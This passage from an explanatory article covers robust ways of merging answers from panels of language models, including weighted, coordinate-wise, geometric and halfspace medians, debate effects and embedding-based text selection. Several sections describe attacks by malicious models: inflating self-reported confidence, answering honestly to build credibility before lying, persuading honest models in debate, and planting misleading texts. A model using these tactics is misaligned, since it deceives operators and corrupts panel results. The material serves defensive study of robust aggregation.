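In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), John Douceur showed that Sybil attacks are always possible without a central authority to vouch for identities, except under unrealistic assumptions, such as all participants having similar resources. No merging rule can solve the problem from the answers alone because, as Acharya and colleagues point out, a corrupted majority can imitate any pattern of honest answers.

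Duplicates can also occur by accident, for instance when two tournament bots call the same underlying model. Some are hard to spot. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, a model from the company Writer, chose the same option on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. A panel that includes both in effect gives one contributor two votes.

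An operator who knows who runs each account can first take the median of each owner's answers, then the median across owners. Charging for entry, as Galton's ox competition did, makes it more expensive to control a majority of the accounts, but not impossible. The operator can also weight each account by its deposit. Splitting a deposit over many accounts then gains nothing, but anyone who supplies half the money can control the result.

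### The weighted median

A *weighted median* gives contributors unequal influence. It is the answer at which the running total of weights, added from the lowest answer upwards, reaches half the total weight. With equal weights, this is the ordinary median. The result stays within the range of the honest answers as long as the wrong contributors, however many there are, hold less than half the total weight.

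A weighted median is risky if the contributors set their own weights. Suppose each model outputs a confidence between 0 and 1, which the panel uses as its weight. On a hard question, seven honest models each give 0.2, for a combined weight of 1.4. Two attackers each give 0.99, for a combined weight of 1.98, or 59 per cent of the total. The attackers can then set the result to any value, whereas an unweighted median would have stayed within the range of the honest answers.

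Claiming 0.99 confidence when everyone else states 0.2 has about the same effect as registering five accounts instead of one. If the honest models had stated 0.8, their combined weight would have been 5.6 and the attack would have failed. The attack therefore works best on difficult questions, where honest models have good reason to be unsure.

A cap on the weights restores some protection. If no weight can be more than r times another, k wrong contributors hold at most kr units of weight for every n − k held by the honest ones. The median can therefore tolerate k wrong contributors whenever

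k < n / (1 + r).

For a panel of nine, that means four with equal weights, two when r = 2 and one when r = 5.

### Weights earned from past accuracy

An attacker cannot simply claim a weight that depends on past accuracy. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, prove that if models answer yes/no questions with independent errors, the most accurate rule weights each vote by the log odds of the model's accuracy. A model that is right with probability x gets a weight of

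ln(x / (1 − x)).

When all models are equally accurate, as with repeated runs of one model, equal weights are best.

These weights can make the panel depend on a single model. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time gets a weight of 2.20. Five models that are right 60 per cent of the time get 0.41 each, or 2.03 together, so the first model decides every question. If its output is unreadable, that output becomes the panel's answer. The weights are optimal only while every model performs as it has in the past, and a sudden malfunction or an attack would change that performance.

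Weighting also helps little when the models are similarly accurate. Kohli's nine judges were right between 64 and 72 per cent of the time, and weighting them by accuracy raised the panel's score from 72.0 to 72.2 per cent.

A model's good record can also be misleading, because its training data may include the outcomes of older questions. Douven found that the large commercial models' apparent advantage over small local ones fell from 35.8 to 8.9 per cent when the comparison used only questions settled after every model's training data ended. Weights based on older questions could therefore give a model too much influence.

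Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, tested credibility weights on teams of small language models in which three hostile agents outnumbered two honest ones. After every question, a separate judge model scored the team's answer, and each agent's credibility score rose or fell according to its contribution. Another language model merged the agents' answers, with or without their credibility scores.

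The scores raised Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 65 to 75.5 per cent. They helped in nearly every combination of model, task and communication pattern, but in one they lowered Mistral 7B's accuracy on research questions by 7 points. As with Wang's learned weights, the one-half limit does not apply here. But because the scores depend on past performance, an attacker could answer honestly until its credibility is high, then lie on a question that matters.

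### Contact before voting

In a debate, each model answers, reads the others' answers and arguments, and may revise its own answer before the panel votes. A wrong model can affect the median by persuading honest ones. On a panel of nine, a single attacker needs to persuade four others to form a majority.

Models sometimes abandon correct answers. *SLMJury* (2026) had three runs of a small model, Qwen3-4B, debate whether answers were correct. In 35 to 40 per cent of the cases where the runs disagreed at first, wrong arguments swayed a run that had been right. Overall accuracy fell only from 87.8 to 87.0 per cent, because runs that all started out right stayed right. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) promised models a payoff for correct answers, but they did not switch from right to wrong significantly less often, and in many cases they switched more often.

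A lone wrong model rarely changes the answer of a correct majority. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), models that started in a correct majority ended up correct more than 97 per cent of the time. A wrong majority was the greater problem because it made models less likely to correct themselves.

Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, found the same tendency to follow the majority. They tested three open models, running debates between three copies of each. When a debate started with two copies against one and ended unanimously, the original majority's answer won 73 to 83 per cent of the time.

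Debate was about one percentage point more accurate than a vote on the first answers for two of the models, and the gain for the third could have been chance. But all three copies agreed on a wrong answer more often after debating than after reconsidering alone, by 3.1 to 7.4 points. On questions where the copies had disagreed at first, they were equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 when they reconsidered alone.

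Models often change their answers before they have written any reasoning. Batra and colleagues made Qwen3.5-9B answer immediately after reading the other copies' messages. In 65 per cent of the cases where it went on to change its answer, it already gave the new one at this point, compared with 22 per cent when it reconsidered alone. Describing a message's author as having a strong track record also influenced the models more than describing the author as a professor, which an attacker could exploit if it can write its own description.

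Debate can also hide the signs of a fragile result. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), one round of debate raised the share of unanimous verdicts from 39.5 to 95.2 per cent, and the number of cases that a single changed vote could reverse fell from ten to two. An operator who checked the answers on either side of the median after such a debate would find them nearly identical, whether right or wrong.

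Collecting every answer before any model sees another's prevents this. In Batra and colleagues' tests, voting on the first answers would have lowered accuracy by about one point at most. Collecting answers first does not remove errors that the models already share, since the copies had a low effective size even when they worked alone.

The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reports that discussion improved accuracy in groups of different models but not in groups of copies, so a varied panel may lose more than a uniform one if its models don't discuss their answers. An operator could let a varied panel debate but keep the median of the first answers for comparison. The survey also reports that giving each model different evidence prevents herding and leads to more substantial revisions. Without discussion, though, the median may ignore an outlying answer from a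 well-informed model.

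## Answers with several parts

Finding a median requires sorting the answers, but many answers have several parts. A judge may score a response on five attributes, a forecaster may divide 100 per cent among several outcomes, and a model may write a paragraph. Such answers have no natural order, so there is no middle one to pick. For example, a project estimate of 10 months and $4 million is neither above nor below one of 12 months and $1 million. *A new method for computing the projection median* explains that statisticians have developed several versions of the median for answers made up of several numbers, and that each version keeps some properties of the ordinary median.

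### The coordinate-wise median

The simplest version, the coordinate-wise median, takes the median of each entry separately. Suppose three models forecast which of three companies will win a contract, and each gives a different company a probability of 1. Their answers are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Every entry has two zeros and a one, so the median is (0, 0, 0). No model gave this answer, and it isn't a probability distribution because its entries add up to 0 instead of 1.

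The medians can also add up to more than 1. If the models answer (0.5, 0.5, 0), (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 0.5, 0.5), the median of every entry is 0.5 and the total is 1.5. Dividing each entry by the total gives a sensible result here, but it doesn't work for (0, 0, 0), where the total is zero. With two outcomes and an odd number of models, the medians always add up to 1, because the model with the middle probability for yes also has the middle probability for no.

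Majority answers to yes/no questions can contradict each other in the same way. Suppose three models predict whether a company will miss its sales target, whether its chief executive will resign, and whether both will happen. The first model answers yes to all three questions. The second predicts only the missed target, so it answers yes, no, no. The third predicts only the resignation, so it answers no, yes, no. Each model's answers are consistent, but the majority answer is yes to each event and no to both happening.

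The one-half breakdown point still holds for each entry, since each is an ordinary median. A wrong minority can't push any entry outside the range of the honest answers for that entry. But (0, 0, 0) also falls within those ranges, so this guarantee doesn't ensure that the entries make sense together.

The result also depends on how the answers are written down. *The Exact Approximation Ratio of Uniformly Rotated Coordinate-wise Median* (2026) has an example with five two-part answers: (0, 0) once, (1, 0) twice and (0, 1) twice. The coordinate-wise median is (0, 0). Turning the axes by 45 degrees means recording the sum and difference of the two entries instead of the entries. The median sum is 1 and the median difference is 0, so the same five answers now give (0.5, 0.5).

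Small shifts in many entries can add up to a large one. If the median of each of d entries is off by δ, the result is δ√d from the truth in straight-line distance. When 20 per cent of the contributors in a large panel answer far too high on every entry, each median moves by 0.32σ. The total shift is then 0.71σ with five entries and 3.2σ with a hundred.

### The geometric median

If each answer is a point, the geometric median is the point with the smallest total straight-line distance to all of them. For the three certain forecasters, it is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). No model proposed this either, but it is a valid forecast and a fair summary of a panel that disagrees completely.

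*On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021) describes the geometric median as a balance of forces. Every answer pulls the result towards itself with a force of one unit, however far away it is, and the result settles where the pulls cancel. When each answer is a single number, that point is the ordinary median.

Suppose three models estimate a building project's duration in months and its cost in millions of dollars, and answer (10, 1), (12, 1) and (11, 4). The geometric median is (11, 1.58), where the three answers pull with equal strength in directions 120 degrees apart. If the third model had put the cost at $400 million, its answer would have pulled with the same strength in the same direction, so the geometric median would still be (11, 1.58). The mean cost would have risen from $2 million to $134 million.

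The first two models both put the cost at $1 million, yet the merged cost is $1.58 million. If each model had given only a cost, one wrong model in three could not have moved the median away from the value the other two shared. It can here because the first two models disagree about the duration, so they pull mostly against each other and only partly oppose the third model's pull. The coordinate-wise median is (11, 1), which protects the cost better by keeping it at $1 million.

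### Computing it

If x₁, …, xₙ are the answers and z is the result, and z is not itself one of the answers, the balance condition is

Σ (xᵢ − z) / ‖xᵢ − z‖ = 0,

where ‖xᵢ − z‖ is the distance from z to xᵢ. Rearranging it gives

z = Σ wᵢxᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = 1 / ‖xᵢ − z‖.

The geometric median is therefore a weighted mean in which distant answers get less weight. Minsker (2013), in *Geometric median and robust estimation in Banach spaces*, points out that it always lies within the region the answers span. If every model's probabilities add up to 1, the merged probabilities do too, and the same holds for budget items that must add up to a total. For the three models that disagreed about the sales target and the resignation, the geometric median is (2/3, 2/3, 1/3). These probabilities are consistent, but rounding each to yes or no brings back the contradiction.

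The formula can't give z directly, because the weights depend on z. *Weiszfeld's iteration* finds it by repeated correction:

1. Start at the mean of the answers.
2. Measure the distance from the current point to each answer.
3. Give each answer a weight of one divided by its distance.
4. Move to the weighted mean.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the point hardly moves.

In the building example, the mean is (11, 2). The first two answers are 1.41 away and get a weight of 0.71 each, while the third is 2 away and gets 0.5. This gives a weighted mean cost of 1.78. Further rounds give 1.67, 1.62 and 1.59, approaching 1.58. If the point landed exactly on an answer, the zero distance would make the weight infinite, so Acharya and colleagues set a small minimum distance. They say the computation takes microseconds for a typical panel of judges, while each judge takes seconds to produce its scores.

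The choice of units matters because distance combines all the entries. If the models had stated costs in units of $100,000, their answers would have been (10, 10), (12, 10) and (11, 40), and the geometric median would have been (11, 10.58), a cost of $1.06 million instead of $1.58 million. *Bayesian Inference on Multivariate Medians and Quantiles* (2019) states that shifting or rotating the data shifts or rotates the geometric median in the same way, but that this does not hold for every rescaling. Acharya and colleagues list "affine equivariance" as a property of the geometric median, a term that normally includes rescaling, but the property they state covers only shifts and rotations. Their judges score every attribute on one scale, which avoids the problem. An operator who combines months with dollars has to decide how many dollars count as much as a month.

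### Minsker's bound

Like the ordinary median, the geometric median breaks down only when at least half the answers are wrong. Minsker's bound says how large the error can be before that. If at least a share 1 − α of the answers lies within a distance r of the truth, with α below one half, then the geometric median lies within

r(1 − α) / √(1 − 2α)

of the truth, wherever the other answers are.

| Share of answers further than r from the truth (α) | Limit on the error |
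|---|---|
| 10% | 1.01r |
| 20% | 1.03r |
| 30% | 1.11r |
| 40% | 1.34r |
| 49% | 3.61r |

The proof uses the balance of pulls. Suppose the result is a distance D from the truth, with D greater than r. Seen from the result, all the good answers lie inside a narrow cone around the direction of the truth. Each of them therefore pulls towards the truth with a force of at least √(1 − r²/D²). The remaining answers can pull the other way with a force of at most 1 each. The pulls balance only if

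(1 − α)√(1 − r²/D²) ≤ α,

and solving this for D gives the bound.

Some arrangements of answers reach the limit. Suppose the building project actually takes 11 months and costs $2.73 million, so the estimates (10, 1) and (12, 1) are both 2 units from the truth. If a faulty parser records the third answer as (11, 0), the geometric median is (11, 0.42), which is 2.31 units from the truth. This is 1.15 times 2, and 1.15 is the factor the formula gives for α = 1/3. For a single number the factor would be 1, because the ordinary median lies within r of the truth whenever more than half the answers do.

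Minsker uses the bound mainly to combine moderately reliable estimates into a very reliable one. Suppose each of nine models has a 10 per cent chance of being further than r from the truth, and their errors are independent. On 99.2 per cent of questions, at most three models are that far off, and the geometric median is then within 1.15r of the truth. Reliability rises from 90 to over 99 per cent, while the guaranteed distance grows by 15 per cent. Shared errors would weaken this gain in the same way as they do when the answer is a single number.

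### Which of the two is safer

Acharya and colleagues object that the coordinate-wise median's errors add up across an answer's d entries, growing by a factor of √d. Their own bound for the geometric median has the same factor, because r has to cover an honest contributor's errors on all d entries. In a large panel with normal, independent errors, a hundred entries and 20 per cent of contributors wrong, the geometric median can be off by about 2.6σ, compared with 3.2σ for the coordinate-wise median. Both errors are small compared with that of a typical honest answer, which is about 10σ from the truth in this case.

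For short lists, the coordinate-wise median can even have the lower proven limit on error. Minsker compares it with the geometric median as a way of merging averages from separate blocks of data. If the user accepts a 10 per cent chance that the error exceeds the limit, the geometric median's limit is lower only for lists of at least 165 entries. For a 1 per cent chance, the list must have at least 15,806 entries. These figures compare proven limits, and the actual errors may be much smaller.

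Acharya and colleagues illustrate their preference with two scores on a scale from 0 to 5. Three honest judges give scores near (2.5, 2.5), and a wrong judge gives (0, 5). Checking each score separately would accept the wrong judge's answer because both scores are within the permitted range, even though the pair is far from the others. They suggest that the coordinate-wise median has the same weakness, but in this example it stays close to the honest scores. If the honest judges give (2.3, 2.4), (2.5, 2.5) and (2.7, 2.6), the coordinate-wise median of all four pairs is (2.4, 2.55), only 0.11 from (2.5, 2.5). The geometric median is (2.5, 2.5), and the mean is (1.88, 3.13).

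The coordinate-wise median did worse in their test with random extremes, probably because two of the three judges sometimes failed on the same response. Suppose the correct score is 2 on all five attributes, on a scale from 0 to 4. One judge gives the correct scores, and the other two each give a random mix of zeros and fours. On about half the attributes, the two wrong judges choose the same extreme and outvote the correct one. The coordinate-wise median then has a root mean square error of 1.41, compared with 0.94 for the mean and 0.79 for the geometric median. The geometric median does better because the two wrong lists usually lie in different directions, so their effects partly cancel. This advantage depends on the wrong judges disagreeing. If both gave zeros throughout, both medians would be zero.

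The coordinate-wise median is harder to manipulate than the geometric median. In the building project example, suppose a third model estimates the cost at $400 million. The second model's operator wants the result as close as possible to that model's estimate of (12, 1). If the operator submits (13, 1) instead, the geometric median moves from (11, 1.58) to about (11.5, 1.87), and its distance from (12, 1) falls from 1.15 to 1.00. The coordinate-wise median stays at (11, 1).

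El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that the gain from such misreporting has no general limit. For any factor, some arrangement of answers lets a contributor bring the geometric median closer to its preferred answer by more than that factor. But large gains require the preferred answer to lie in a very precise position, and the gain is limited when there are many other contributors whose answers are drawn from a smooth distribution. They worry more about a vicious circle in which everyone exaggerates on the most disputed entry until the other entries hardly count.

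### The halfspace median

A third version, due to John Tukey, is the *halfspace median*, the point with the greatest *depth*. When answers have two entries, a point's depth is the smallest share of answers that any line through it can leave on one side, including answers on the line itself. When they have three, a plane replaces the line. For a single number, the halfspace median is the ordinary median.

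The halfspace median has a breakdown point of one half only when each answer is a single number, although Acharya and colleagues state that this holds in any number of dimensions. Donoho and Gasko (1992), in *Breakdown Properties of Location Estimates Based on Halfspace Depth and Projected Outlyingness*, prove that the breakdown point for lists with d entries is at least 1/(d + 1), and can be as high as 1/3 if the honest answers are symmetric. Liu, Luo and Zuo (2016), in *The limit of finite sample breakdown point of Tukey's halfspace median*, show that it approaches 1/3 as the sample grows, under a weaker symmetry condition.

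Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt (2020), in *When does the Tukey Median work?*, add that the figure is lower when wrong answers replace honest ones instead of joining them.

| Entries in each answer | Any honest answers | Symmetric honest answers, wrong ones added | Symmetric honest answers, some replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 5 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

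Their example for the last column has four answers at the corners of a flat square in three-dimensional space. The centre of the square is the only halfspace median, with a depth of 1/2. If one corner moves far above the square, the four answers form a tall pyramid with a triangular base. Every point in the pyramid has a depth of 1/4, so they all tie as medians, including the point at the top. One wrong answer in four can therefore move a halfspace median any distance. The coordinate-wise and geometric medians would both stay near the other three answers.

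If three judges' lists don't lie on one line, the halfspace median offers no protection against a wrong judge. Every point in the triangle between the lists has a depth of 1/3, including the wrong judge's own list, so they all tie. Breaking the tie by taking the centroid of the triangle gives the mean.

The halfspace median has two advantages. A change of units doesn't affect it. And when the honest answers are normally distributed, Zhu and colleagues show that the error from a small wrong minority is within a constant factor of the best possible, without the extra factor of √d. They also describe another rule, which finds the symmetric distribution that best fits the answers and has a breakdown point of one half.

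Acharya and colleagues also call exact computation prohibitive for lists of five or more entries. That may be too pessimistic for a dozen judges, since the time rises steeply with the number of entries but much less with the number of answers. The weak guarantee is the better reason not to use this median on a small panel.

### Choosing among texts

Texts can't be averaged or sorted, so an operator who wants to use a median first has to turn them into numbers. For example, Jo's system, DecentLLMs, has a group of evaluators score each text and chooses the one with the highest median score. A single model wrote the winning text, so it isn't an incoherent mixture. The system also avoids a weakness of networks in which a leader proposes one text and the others vote on it. Jo notes that such a vote can approve a mediocre text even though a better one exists.

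The median protects this system against dishonest evaluators, but not against a text that misleads honest ones. Wang, Chen and Gong (2026) tested this in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*. Their language-model agents worked in groups of ten on 500 tasks in education, finance, health care, law and news, and for each task two members of one group were malicious. All five existing merging rules they compared were vulnerable, including the median of evaluators' scores, and the strongest attacks had success rates of up to 100 per cent. The malicious agents wrote texts but did not control the evaluators. If a text misleads most of the evaluators, the median score will be wrong too.

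Wang and colleagues propose comparing the texts with each other instead. A separate model converts each text into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. Taking a median of these lists would give a list that matches no text, so the rule selects the existing text that is most similar to its nearest neighbours. With ten texts, of which at most two are malicious, the rule adds up each text's similarity to the six others closest to it. At least five of a malicious text's six neighbours must be honest, so it can't score well just by resembling its accomplice.

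This rule reduced the attacks' success to nearly zero. Its guarantee depends on honest texts being close to the correct answer. If every honest text has a similarity above 0.99 to the correct answer, where 1 means the same direction, the selected text is certain to have a similarity above about 0.90. However, if most honest agents make the same mistake, the rule will favour the text that best expresses that mistake.

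Similar embeddings also don't imply equally sound reasoning. Xu and Ounis (2026), in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, tested texts that reached the same verdict as the honest agents but gave corrupted reasons. The honest texts varied so much that most of the corrupted texts were no further from the centre than the honest ones. At a threshold that wrongly rejected 5 per cent of honest texts, an embedding model detected at most 8 per cent of the corrupted ones. A much simpler comparison of words detected 38 to 80 per cent.

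Xu and Ounis found that requiring a stricter answer format reduced the spread of the honest texts to about a twentieth of its earlier value. The corrupted texts stayed as far from the centre as before, which made it possible to distinguish them from the honest ones.
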